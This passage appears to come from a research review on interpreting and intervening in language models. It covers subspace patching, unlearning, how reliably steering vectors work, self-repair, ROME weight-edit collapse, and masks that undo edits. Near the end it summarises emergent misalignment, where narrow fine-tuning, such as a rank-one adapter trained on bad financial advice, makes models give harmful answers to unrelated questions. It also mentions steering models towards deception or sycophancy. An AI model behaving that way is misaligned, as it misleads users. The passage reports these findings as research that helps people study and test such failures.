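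*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a more specific explanation, which also casts doubt on a popular way of locating concepts. Activation patching means running a model on one input but replacing some activations with those from another. Subspace patching replaces only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. If the output changes as though a concept had changed, researchers using this method infer that the model represents the concept along that direction.

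A patch can produce the intended output without changing the unit that normally carries the signal. For example, suppose a network has three hidden units, which hold (x, 0, x) for an input x. Its output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it returns x. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant: it could affect the output, but it is always zero. Patching from an input of 3 into an input of 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally, changes the units from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1). The output changes from 1 to 3, which is what the network returns for an input of 3, even though the patch leaves the third unit unchanged.

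Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that mention two names, repeat one of them, and should end with the other. Replacing all the neuron activations of one MLP strengthened the model's preference for the correct name by 8%. Replacing only their component along a single optimised direction weakened it by 46.7%. When they removed the part of that direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, the effect fell to 13.5%. In the same test, the effect of a direction in the residual stream fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. An effect above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

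They also show that a patch along one direction roughly corresponds to a rank-one weight edit. ROME could therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact, as the results from Hase and colleagues would suggest.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". They show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, and argue that the cases found in practice result from how the directions were trained and evaluated. They still credit the examples with advancing the field.

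The three-unit network lends some support to this objection, because rotating its coordinates turns the supposedly illusory direction into the faithful one, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that no such rotation is natural in a real transformer, because it would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream. Their GPT-2 result could also mean that the MLP contains two real signals that normally cancel, which they consider unlikely but do not rule out. The disagreement is over what a successful patch reveals about the original computation. A dormant direction may be enough for someone who only wants to change the output, although its effects on other inputs are harder to predict.

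### Where localisation has helped

Changing an answer is easier than removing the knowledge behind it. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested ways to remove knowledge from Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They distinguish a lookup stage, in which MLPs add facts about a subject to the residual stream, from an extraction stage, in which later components turn the relevant fact into an answer. Editing the extraction stage could change the answer to one kind of question while leaving the old fact available to another.

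For facts about which sport an athlete plays, Guo and colleagues located the lookup stage by training simple classifiers to predict the sport from each layer's activations. They chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest. For more varied facts, they identified the components that write the answer directly, then the MLPs that contribute most to the answer through those components. They fine-tuned only the selected MLPs so that the model would give new answers, while also training on other facts and ordinary text to limit side effects.

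They then tested the edited model with multiple-choice questions about the edited facts. In a second test, they retrained it on half of the original facts and checked whether the other half came back. Edits to the lookup MLPs were more robust in both tests than edits chosen by causal tracing, which were often no more robust than training the whole model. Edits to the same number of randomly chosen weights were also less robust, so the advantage does not come just from changing fewer weights.

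These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. Guo and colleagues confirm that a location's effect on the output is a poor guide to where to intervene. They also measure whether the old fact survives the edit, which a rewrite score does not. Their method requires an account of how the model recalls facts, and some manual work to apply it to each kind of fact.

Localisation may also help to limit the cost of changing general behaviour. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use a steering vector to choose which attention heads and MLP neurons to edit. For each one, they calculate g, the cosine between its average output and the steering vector. A component with output matrix W then receives the rank-one edit

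ΔW = λ v̂k̂ᵀ, where λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

Here v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1, and k̂ is the vector Wᵀv̂, also scaled to length 1. The edit therefore strengthens or weakens what the component already writes along the steering vector and leaves its output in other directions unchanged. The settings ρ and α control the size of the edits and how many components are edited. With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.4, the threshold ρα is 0.2. A component with g = 0.5 gets λ = 1, one with g = −0.3 gets λ = −0.33, and one with g = 0.15 gets no edit.

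Sun and colleagues compared the method with three kinds of steering, at equal performance on unrelated tasks. They report that it beat the best of these by an average of 17.2% in refusing disguised harmful requests, 9.8% in preferring true answers and 12.2% in shortening written reasoning. In one of the two models tested for refusal, an ordinary steering vector at a single layer did about as well as the method. The edits for refusal and truthfulness mainly changed a few attention heads, while those for shorter reasoning were spread over MLP neurons in many layers.

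The main comparisons do not show how much of the improvement comes from choosing the right components. Some of it might come from the form of the edits, which depend on the input, whereas steering adds a fixed vector. A more direct test would apply edits of the same form and size to randomly chosen heads and neurons.

### Controlling neurons that gradients miss

Language models have hundreds of thousands of neurons, so researchers often search them by gradient attribution, which ranks neurons by how much a tiny change in each would affect the output. Liu found that these rankings can put the neurons that control a behaviour near the bottom. The neuron that makes Qwen3-4B reply in Chinese ranked in the lowest few percent. The neuron that makes Llama 3.1 8B multiply instead of adding ranked last in a pool of 61.

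Let M be the score of the target answer minus the score of the usual one. Adding a dose t of a neuron's outgoing column v changes M to approximately

M₀ + t(∇M·v) + ½t²(vᵀHv)

where M₀ is the original value, ∇M is the gradient and H contains the second derivatives, which measure curvature. Attribution uses only the middle term. If v is nearly perpendicular to ∇M, that term is close to zero at any dose, even if a large dose changes the answer.

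Suppose a later neuron is inactive until its input exceeds 1, and then raises M by 5 for each unit above 1. If M is −3 and the input is 0, the gradient is zero, so attribution predicts no effect. But increasing the input to 2 raises M to 2 and flips the answer.

Liu argues that attribution misses the controlling neurons because they write away from the readout direction, the direction from which the model reads off the behaviour, and later layers turn this change into a decision. This can't be the whole explanation, because a gradient also counts indirect effects through later layers. It is near zero only if those layers barely respond to small changes, as the experiments on activation plateaus suggest. Liu also reports that the multiplication neuron writes along its readout direction, yet attribution missed it too. Timing may matter in that case, because the gradient concerned only the next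 token and the switch takes about eight tokens to appear.

Attribution also gives higher scores to neurons with long outgoing columns, because the estimate grows with the length of v. Intervening on those neurons makes the output collapse at lower doses.

Liu's alternative, which needs no gradients, runs the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, ranks neurons by the difference in their average activation, and discards those without a usable range of doses. On Qwen2.5-3B, it recovered all four neurons already known to control refusal, while the 20 neurons with the highest gradient scores included none of them. These four may have been easy for the method to recover, because Liu generally finds controlling neurons through such contrasts. The success rate over all the selected neurons is better evidence. Intervening on the neurons chosen by Liu's method changed the behaviour in 54 of 456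 combinations of neuron and prompt, compared with 18 of 480 for the gradient ranking.

The result applies to simple next-token gradients and single neurons, but Ernst and colleagues used corrected gradients to find small sets of neurons that worked well.

### What localisation is good for

Localisation can narrow the search for where to intervene, but a high rank doesn't guarantee a useful target. In Llama 3.1 8B, Liu's contrast placed six neurons that influence refusal among the top 50 of 301,056, few enough to test one by one. Five of the six were found by the same kind of search, so this result is weak evidence of how many such neurons the method misses. The top neuron had no usable dose, and none of 18 other high-ranking candidates passed Liu's later tests. Super weights are also easy to locate, yet training only the top-ranked weights left OLMo-1B performing no better than chance.

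Knowing where a computation happens suggests where to intervene, but that suggestion still has to be tested by intervening. Success at the chosen location is weak evidence on its own, because ROME edits succeed at nearly every layer. Comparing the intervention with an equally large change elsewhere is more informative. The comparison should measure the outcome that matters for the purpose, such as whether a supposedly erased fact returns when the model is asked a different question.

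## Does the same intervention have the same effect on every input?

A steering vector that strengthens a behaviour on average can weaken it on many individual inputs. In one test on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, steering Llama 2 7B Chat towards a behaviour made that behaviour less likely on about a third of the questions. Removing a component from a model also affects some inputs much more than others, partly because later layers compensate for the loss.

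### Measuring the effect on one input

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, made the first detailed study of how steering varies between inputs. Their questions have two possible answers, one of which shows the target behaviour. For each question they computed

m = (score of the answer that shows the behaviour) − (score of the other answer)

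This difference is the log-odds of the behaviour when only the two answers are considered. Tan and colleagues measured m at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope they call the steerability. A slope near zero means the vector has little effect on that question, and a negative slope means it shifts the answer in the wrong direction.

An average slope does not show how much the effect varies between questions. Slopes of 4, 1 and −2 have the same average as three slopes of 1. Slopes also do not show whether the answer changes. If m starts at −6 and the slope is 2, a strength of 1.5 raises m to −3. The probability of the behaviour rises from 0.2% to 4.7%, but the model still prefers the other answer.

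### Reversed effects and answer position

Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen1.5 14B Chat on 40 datasets, most with 1,000 questions about an assistant's personality or attitudes. They used 40% of each dataset to build the vector by the usual difference of averages, 10% to choose settings and 50% for testing.

Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half of the questions had negative slopes. A random vector would presumably give negative slopes on about half of the questions, so on those datasets the steering vector was hardly better than chance at moving answers in the intended direction.

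Part of the variation came from the layout of the questions. The answers were labelled A and B, and Tan and colleagues randomised which label marked the target behaviour, but some vectors still worked much better when the target answer was B, and others when it was A. Suppose that each unit of strength raises the score of the target answer by 1 and the score of "B" by 2, whichever answer B marks. The slope is then 3 when B is the target answer and −1 when A is. The average slope of 1 suggests that the vector works, even though it has the wrong effect on half of the questions.

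The bias that Tan and colleagues found changes the slope, and balancing the data did not remove it. Models' familiar tendency to favour one answer position instead changes where m starts, and a researcher can correct for it by adjusting the scores. In many datasets, answer labels and the choice between "Yes" and "No" left most of the variation unexplained.

Datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. When Tan and colleagues added instructions to the prompt, the vectors usually still worked, but less well on average. They tended to transfer worse when the instructions had changed the model's unsteered behaviour, though this relationship was weak. Even a weak relationship is inconvenient, because people often want to steer a model towards something it does not normally do.

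### Can the training examples predict success?

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in the activations used to build the vector. For each of 36 of these behaviours, they built a vector in Llama 2 7B Chat from 250 training questions and tested it on 500 test questions. Depending on the dataset, the vector shifted the model away from the intended behaviour on 3% to 50% of the test questions.

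Changing the training prompts did not prevent the reversals. Braun and colleagues tried seven formats, with and without instructions, worked examples and a supplied answer. With each format, between 29% and 43% of questions moved the wrong way, and no format was clearly best. Vectors from different formats performed similarly, even though some pointed in very different directions (cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86). With 200 or more examples, vectors built from different samples in the same format were almost identical, so more examples would not have helped much and sampling noise cannot explain the reversals.

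Two properties of the training activations did predict success. The first is how closely the difference for each pair of examples aligns with the average difference. The second is how well the two sets of activations separate along the steering vector, which Braun and colleagues measured by

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions of the two sets along the vector, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 1 and −1, standard deviations of 0.5 give a d′ of 4 and almost no overlap. Standard deviations of 2 give a d′ of 1 and a large overlap. Datasets with closer alignment and a higher d′ had larger average effects and fewer reversed questions.

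Bas and Novak (2025) seem to contradict this. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (which also appeared as *What Can We Actually Steer?*), they studied 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and found almost no correlation (−0.045) between separation and success. However, they measured separation as the raw difference between the two sets, without dividing by the spread within each. They also scored free text by how strongly it showed a trait, whereas Braun and colleagues measured the change in a choice between two answers.

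*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) provides evidence that the spread matters. Its main measure is the squared length of the average difference divided by the total variance within the two sets. If the difference has length 10 and each set has a total variance of 50, the ratio is 1. If each set's variance is 500, the ratio falls to 0.1 for the same difference. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76.

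They also simulated activations that mixed one known behaviour direction with many irrelevant ones. The ratio tended to be higher the closer the calculated vector pointed to the known direction (rank correlation 0.91). This suggests that steering fails when the calculated vector is far from the direction the model uses. But the simulation assumes that such a direction exists, and some real behaviours may not have one.

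A direction that detects a behaviour does not necessarily control it. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions in the outputs of attention heads that identify a concept well but reliably suppress it when added. A short test of the vector would reveal this reversal, which cannot be seen from how well the direction separates examples with the concept from those without it.

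### Which behaviours respond to steering?

Bas and Novak compared steering to a simple instruction, such as "You are" followed by a description of a trait. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how strongly it showed the trait.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Instruction to Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception or sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
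| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen general dispositions but cannot supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. The low scores for public figures fit this conclusion. The ranking of the other categories is less certain, because elsewhere in the paper persona archetypes reach higher peak scores than personality traits. Bas and Novak also applied every vector at layer 15, which may not suit every behaviour.

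Steering made answers much less relevant and coherent in these tests. The average score for relevance to the question was 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. Coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3. These averages cover all trials, so they probably include some where the steering was too strong to be useful.

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, varied concepts, prompts and strengths together, producing 1.4 million steered answers from three models with 1.7 to 3 billion weights. They counted an attempt as successful only if the answer showed the concept and still addressed the prompt coherently. Success rates ranged from 11% to 23%, depending on the model and how the vector was built. Rates were 7% to 15% for surface features such as emojis or capital letters, and 13% to 30% for broader features such as tone or persona. These rates seem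 to pool all the strengths tested, so a well-chosen strength would succeed more often.

The range of strengths that worked varied greatly between concepts and somewhat less between prompts. For some concepts, a small increase in strength took the output from no visible effect to incoherent text. A single strength for all concepts would therefore be too weak for some and too strong for others.

### Predicting the result for a particular prompt

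The separation measures describe a whole dataset and cannot identify which inputs steering will move the wrong way. Fan and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict, from activations at the first six generated tokens, whether steering would be too weak, successful or too strong. The classifier compares the steered activations with those the model computes for the same tokens without steering.

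For vectors built from average differences, the classifier's macro-F1 was about 0.80 on familiar concepts and 0.72 on new ones. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, gives each outcome equal weight, and equals 1 for perfect prediction. The classifier can speed up the search for a good steering strength, but it can't predict anything until the steered model has started running on a prompt.

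Failures also have different causes. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) grouped failed prompts by their activations. In the most common group, which made up 30% to 90% of failures depending on the concept family, the activations pointed away from the steering direction. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model did not represent the concept for those prompts.

Increasing the strength of an intervention is a poor remedy when a prompt resists it. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) found that about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at ordinary strengths. A multiplier of 8 shifted the answer scores for almost all of them but often made the text incoherent or irrelevant, so a shift in answer scores does not guarantee that steering will work in free text.

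### Later layers can compensate for a missing part

A model's computation can also reduce the effect of a change. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this by removing single layers from a model with seven billion weights as it completed 1,209 factual prompts. To remove an attention block, they replaced its output with its output from a different prompt. They measured how much each later block raised or lowered the score of the original answer, compared with the normal run.

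In one example, removing the attention output at layer 18 caused the attention block at layer 20 to contribute more. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, a common technique that switches parts off at random and might have taught the model to cope with missing parts.

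Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same kind of compensation, called self-repair, for single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, and removing it lowers the final score by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, so removing the head raised the correct token's score.

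Normalisation accounts for a substantial part of self-repair, possibly 30%. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so rescaling it to a standard length amplifies what remains. Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head makes the rescaling 2% stronger. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5.

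Because later layers can compensate for a removed component (self-repair), a small effect from removing it is weak evidence that it does little in the intact model. These experiments only removed components, so they do not show that later layers compensate in the same way for an added vector.

### Returning to the question while still being steered

Some models recover more visibly from an added vector. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and academic topics while steering them towards something unrelated. The steering directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many directions, which often correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers adjusted the strength for each direction until the models' first attempts at an answer averaged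 a score of 30 out of 100.

In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was steered towards body positions while answering a question about probability. It began with standing and sitting, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75, although the second still contained an irrelevant law from optics.

Llama 3.3 70B restarted explicitly in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8% of them. This rate of improvement was below 1% in each of the four smaller models. None of 7,892 answers without steering contained an explicit restart. The measure misses cases where a model returns to the topic without announcing it. The comparison includes only one large model, so size may not be the reason for the difference.

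Off-topic text alone can prompt a restart, so the model need not detect the steering itself. McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the off-topic beginnings of these answers and let it continue. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded. Under steering, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases and about half of its corrections succeeded, so continued steering made recovery harder.

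It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. With steering active, its continuations scored 8.7 with no prior text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage of the same length, and 54.5 after a passage in which it had corrected itself. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text explains only about half of the improvement. Selection may explain some of the rest, because they took the self-corrected passages from answers in which the correction had succeeded.

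Setting 26 of the autoencoder's directions to zero lowered the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing random directions did not lower it. An instruction to stop and return to the topic raised the rate to 14.8%. The wording of a prompt can thus affect how long a steering vector continues to influence an answer, whether the steering is protective or hostile.

### Adapting the change to each input

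If one vector suits some inputs and not others, an obvious response is to compute a different change for each input. Semantics-adaptive steering, or SADI, which Wang, Yang and Peng (2025) introduced in *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors*, first finds the activations that differ most, on average, between correct and incorrect answers. For a new input, it replaces each selected activation a with

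a′ = a(1 + δ)

and leaves the others alone. The setting δ controls the strength. With δ = 0.5, an activation of 2 becomes 3 and an activation of −2 becomes −3. The training examples decide which activations to change, but the input decides in which direction they move.

On seven multiple-choice tasks, Llama 2 7B Chat averaged 64.9% without steering, 68.4% with a fixed vector and 70.1% with SADI, which adapts to each input, applied to attention heads. SADI beat the fixed vector on six of the seven tasks, but most of its advantage came from two of them, completing short stories and choosing causes or effects. Steering that adapts to the input can still do harm, since applying SADI to the residual stream instead lowered accuracy on the story task from 65.1% to 56.0%. These accuracies are averages, so they don't show whether SADI pushed fewer inputs the wrong way than the fixed vector did.

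Some other adaptive methods change only activations below a threshold, some choose a strength for each context, and *IDEEA* (2026) matches the input to clusters of activations. Ordinary steering always adds the same vector, so an inspector can measure its length, compare its direction with others and test it at several strengths. Adaptive methods give up this practical advantage, because the inspector has to examine the rule that sets the change and the range of changes it produces.

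SADI is a fairly simple case, because its rule is just a list of activations and one multiplier, and the change is never longer than δ times the original activation vector. A trained function that sets both direction and strength would be much harder to check, since it could work well on every tested input and still add an unsuitable vector on a new one.

### Reporting the whole distribution

To be credible, a paper that claims control over a model's behaviour should report the average effect and the shares of inputs on which behaviour shifts as intended, barely shifts, or shifts the opposite way. It should also report how many answers change. For multiple-choice tests, separate results for each answer position would expose the bias that Tan and colleagues found. Comparison with a random vector of the same length shows how many reversals to expect by chance.

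A model writing free text can give different answers to the same prompt even without steering. Researchers therefore need several answers per prompt, with and without the intervention, to tell a real reversal from random variation. For adaptive methods, they should also report how the length and direction of the added vector vary.

The test set should be large enough to reveal rare failures and should include prompts unlike those used to build the vector. If the effect reverses on none of 500 independent test inputs, the true reversal rate could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence, or 6,000 reversals in a million similar requests.

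## Do small weight edits leave other behaviour unchanged?

Most small weight edits leave a model's general abilities nearly intact, but some do not, and the usual tests don't always show which. ROME rewrites a fact with a rank-one update to one MLP matrix. In GPT-2 XL, rewriting about one fact in 300 ruined the model because of a flaw in ROME's code. Edits that avoid this collapse often fail to revise related facts, and the damage from many edits adds up. A rank-one adapter can also change behaviour far outside its training data. For example, one trained on bad financial advice can make a model give harmful answers on other subjects.

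### A single edit that ruins a model

In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME to insert a single false fact at a time into GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B, restoring the original model before each edit. They counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity passed 1,000. From a set of 21,919 facts, 77 caused a collapse in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama 2.

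A collapsed model loses almost all its abilities. The worst edit to GPT-J raised its perplexity from 50 to about 184,000. Its accuracy on PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 75% to 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 61% to zero.

Editing studies usually check for side effects with a locality score, which measures whether the model still gives the same answers to a sample of unrelated questions. This score can be badly wrong about a single edit. When Yang and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to name Microsoft instead of Apple as the maker of a product called Motion, the model got a perfect locality score of 1, although its perplexity had risen to 6,275 and its PIQA accuracy was close to chance. An edit that moved Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto got a locality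 score of 0 but barely changed perplexity or PIQA accuracy. The score depends on a few short completions, which even a broken model can get right. Averages over thousands of edits also hide a failure that affects one fact in 300.

### Two keys where the formula has one

ROME's published formula uses a single key for the subject, k\*, averaged over short passages that end with its name. The released code also used a second key, k°, which it computed from the prompt with nothing in front. The update it actually applied was

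ΔW = (v\* − Wk°)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk°)

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024, *Rebuilding ROME*) and Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024, *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*) found this mismatch independently.

The mismatch does little harm when the two keys are similar. Suppose again that keys have two uncorrelated entries with average squares of 100 and 1, and that k\* is (1, 1). The denominator is 1.01 if k° is also (1, 1), but 0.04 if k° is (1, 0.03). In the second case, the edit still gives the intended value for k°, but an ordinary mention of the subject, with the key (1, 1), receives about 25 times the intended correction. An unrelated input with the key (1, 0) receives 25% of the intended correction instead of 1%.

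In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for the edits that caused a collapse and 9.60 for normal ones. The numerator was also about twice as large for the edits that caused a collapse, so their change to the matrix was roughly 500 times as long. Both kinds of edit make a rank-one change to the same matrix, so they are distinguished by the length of the change rather than its rank or location.

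In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the collapses involved a subject that was a single token at the start of the prompt. The first token of a text can attend only to itself, and in these models its activations differ greatly from those of later tokens. With a passage in front, the same word becomes an ordinary later token, which is why k\* and k° differ so much. Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B place a special marker at the start of every text, so the subject never comes first. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, these models collapsed too. The 21 collapses in Llama 2 instead involved subjects that end in a full stop, such as "Call Cobbs, Jr.", and Yang and colleagues did not find the reason.

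The explanation also predicts new cases. Benz and colleagues tried three edits to GPT-2 XL that the earlier studies had not used. Editing the model to place China in Antarctica, with "China" as the first word of the prompt, raised perplexity about 50-fold. Perplexity stayed normal when the subject was "Sri Lanka", which comes first but has more than one token, and when it was "Germany", a single token in the middle of the prompt. For the China edit, the denominator and the length of the update were both about a thousand times outside their normal range. A program can calculate both numbers before anyone uses the edited model, so it could reject such an edit.

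### What the repair costs

The fix is to use the same key everywhere. In 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J, r-ROME, the corrected version from Gupta and colleagues, made updates orders of magnitude smaller in the problem cases and raised the locality score from 75.8 to 80.6 out of 100. The new answer was still more probable than the old one for 99.7% of the facts.

The facts that used to cause a collapse are so rare that they barely affect that average. Yang and colleagues made the same correction and tested it on those facts alone. The highest perplexity in GPT-2 XL fell from 26,085 to 70.7, close to the original 68.8, but only 5% of the edits now worked. The success rate was 31% in GPT-J and 19% in Llama 2, compared with over 90% for normal facts.

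The edits failed because the corrected formula attaches the new answer to k\*, while a prompt that opens with the subject still produces k°. Adding a random passage before the prompt raised the success rate to 100% in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and to 91% in Llama 2. Even then, only 17% to 33% of the edits carried over to rephrased prompts. Unless the user also changes the prompt, the repair mostly replaces a destroyed model with a failed edit for these facts. That is a much better outcome, but the repaired ROME still cannot edit every fact.

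### Damage from many edits

A model that needs one correction will usually need more. In their first study, Yang and colleagues applied 107 edits one after another, keeping the earlier edits in place, using either ordinary facts or the 107 facts that had caused a collapse in at least one model. They compared ROME with MEMIT, with fine-tuning that limits how far each weight can move, and with MEND, in which a second trained network predicts the weight change. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B. Natural Questions is a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine.

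| Edits applied | Perplexity | PIQA | LAMBADA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 78.5% | 68.1% | 18.6% |
| 107 ordinary facts, ROME | 37.5 | 78.0% | 67.3% | 17.3% |
| 107 ordinary facts, MEMIT | 99.8 | 70.7% | 49.2% | 1.2% |
| 107 ordinary facts, limited fine-tuning | 2,170 | 57.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 107 ordinary facts, MEND | 44,600 | 51.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 107 difficult facts, ROME | 119 billion | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

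Yang and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT preserve a model's abilities when the edited facts are ordinary. Their figures support this for ROME but hardly for MEMIT, after which Llama 2 failed nearly all the Natural Questions it had answered before. The loss would have looked modest on PIQA alone. Questions that require the model to produce a fact seem to reveal the damage sooner.

On the difficult facts, the model collapsed within 60 edits for nearly every combination of method and model. MEMIT kept GPT-2 XL stable, but only 23 of its 107 edits worked, so the model may have avoided collapse mainly because MEMIT changed so little.

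Gupta and colleagues extended the sequence to 5,000 edits of GPT-J. With the original code, the model collapsed and preferred the new answer for only 62% of the edited facts. With the repaired code, it preferred the new answer for 98%, and its performance on other language tasks held up much better. But its locality score, which measures how well knowledge of other facts is preserved, was 59.5. That is closer to the collapsed model's 52.1 than to the 80.6 scored when each edit started from a fresh model.

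The updates also grew larger as editing continued. The repair removes the sudden failure, but Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the model still gradually loses ability at this scale, which they regard as a limitation of ROME itself. Later methods try to keep damage from building up by restricting each edit to directions that other facts do not use.

### Related facts and the survival of the old answer

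Some side effects of an edit are desirable. If an edit changes the capital of France to Lyon, the model's answers to many other questions should change too, such as which city the French government sits in. Researchers call these ripple effects. A model that says the capital is Lyon but still places the government in Paris has learned to repeat a statement without learning the fact it expresses.

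Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, cite several studies in which current editing methods failed to carry changes through to related facts. Edits can also affect answers to unrelated questions. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier finding by Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues that placing text about an edited fact before an unrelated question can pull the model's answer towards the edit's target.

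Holmov and colleagues propose that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact without erasing it. To test this, they looked for a small part of the edited matrix that every edit depends on. They trained a mask, a grid of zeros and ones the same size as the matrix, and multiplied each edited weight by its entry in the grid. The training favoured masks that made the old answer more probable than the new one, removed no more than about a tenth of the weights, and kept the model's other predictions close to the original. For ROME, they trained a single mask on 3,000 edits and tested it on 1,700 others. For MEMIT, they made 1,000 edits at once for training and another 1,000 for testing.

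| Method and model | Original perplexity | After editing | After masking | Unseen edits reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 17.8 | 44.5 | 25.7 | 82% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 9.5 | 9.6 | 10.1 | 79% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.4 | 8.1 | 7.8 | 68% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 17.8 | 17.9 | 19.0 | 74% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.5 | 78% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.4 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 70% |

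An edit counts as reversed if the old answer is again more probable than the new one. In GPT-2 XL, the mask reversed about 75% to 90% of ROME edits, depending on the kind of fact. It also reversed 77% of edits for ten kinds of fact absent from its training set, so it had not simply learned a list of common answers.

Most ROME edits to GPT-2 XL seem to do little damage to general prediction, but a few do a great deal. The rise in perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5 is a mean, so it probably doesn't describe a typical edit. Holmov and colleagues list single edits with perplexities of 748, 1,092 and 1,196. They also list one of 21.8 million, which the mean must leave out, because that value alone would have raised the mean of all 4,700 edits above 4,000. When Yang and colleagues tested 1,000 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL on normal facts, the worst raised perplexity only from 68.8 to 74.3, measured on a different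 set of texts.

It is less clear what the mask reveals about how edits work. Holmov and colleagues traced how much each layer contributed to the answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP contributed 35 times as much as before, and attention in later layers then contributed much more too, while later MLPs behaved roughly as before. The mask removed the extra contribution from attention. Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits work by drawing excessive attention to a strong new signal, which prevents the old fact from reaching the output.

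The old fact's survival is unsurprising, since ROME changes one matrix and leaves every other layer as it was. Undoing the whole update would restore the old answer every time. The more interesting result is that one fixed set of positions works for unrelated edits. When Holmov and colleagues kept the mask active during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They call the masked weights necessary for editing, although more than a third of the edits succeeded without them.

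If the old fact survives outside the edited matrix, that would explain why edits fail to carry over to related facts. Questions about those related facts could still retrieve the old version, as multiple-choice questions did in the tests by Guo and colleagues.

### Narrow training with broad results

Weight edits made by training can also change behaviour unrelated to the training data. Jan Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) then produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, and showed that a single rank-one adapter is enough to cause it.

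Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the rank-one result in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with the financial data. They asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each during training, and an automated judge rated the answers. The share of coherent but misaligned answers rose sharply soon after training began. Their adapter had a large fixed multiplier, so its low rank did not make it small in magnitude.

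Rao and colleagues also ran StrongREJECT, a test of whether a model complies with openly harmful requests, and found no strong sign of misalignment on it. The adapter made the model give bad answers to innocent questions but did not generally make it more willing to help with harmful requests. A safety test containing only such requests would therefore have missed most of the effect.

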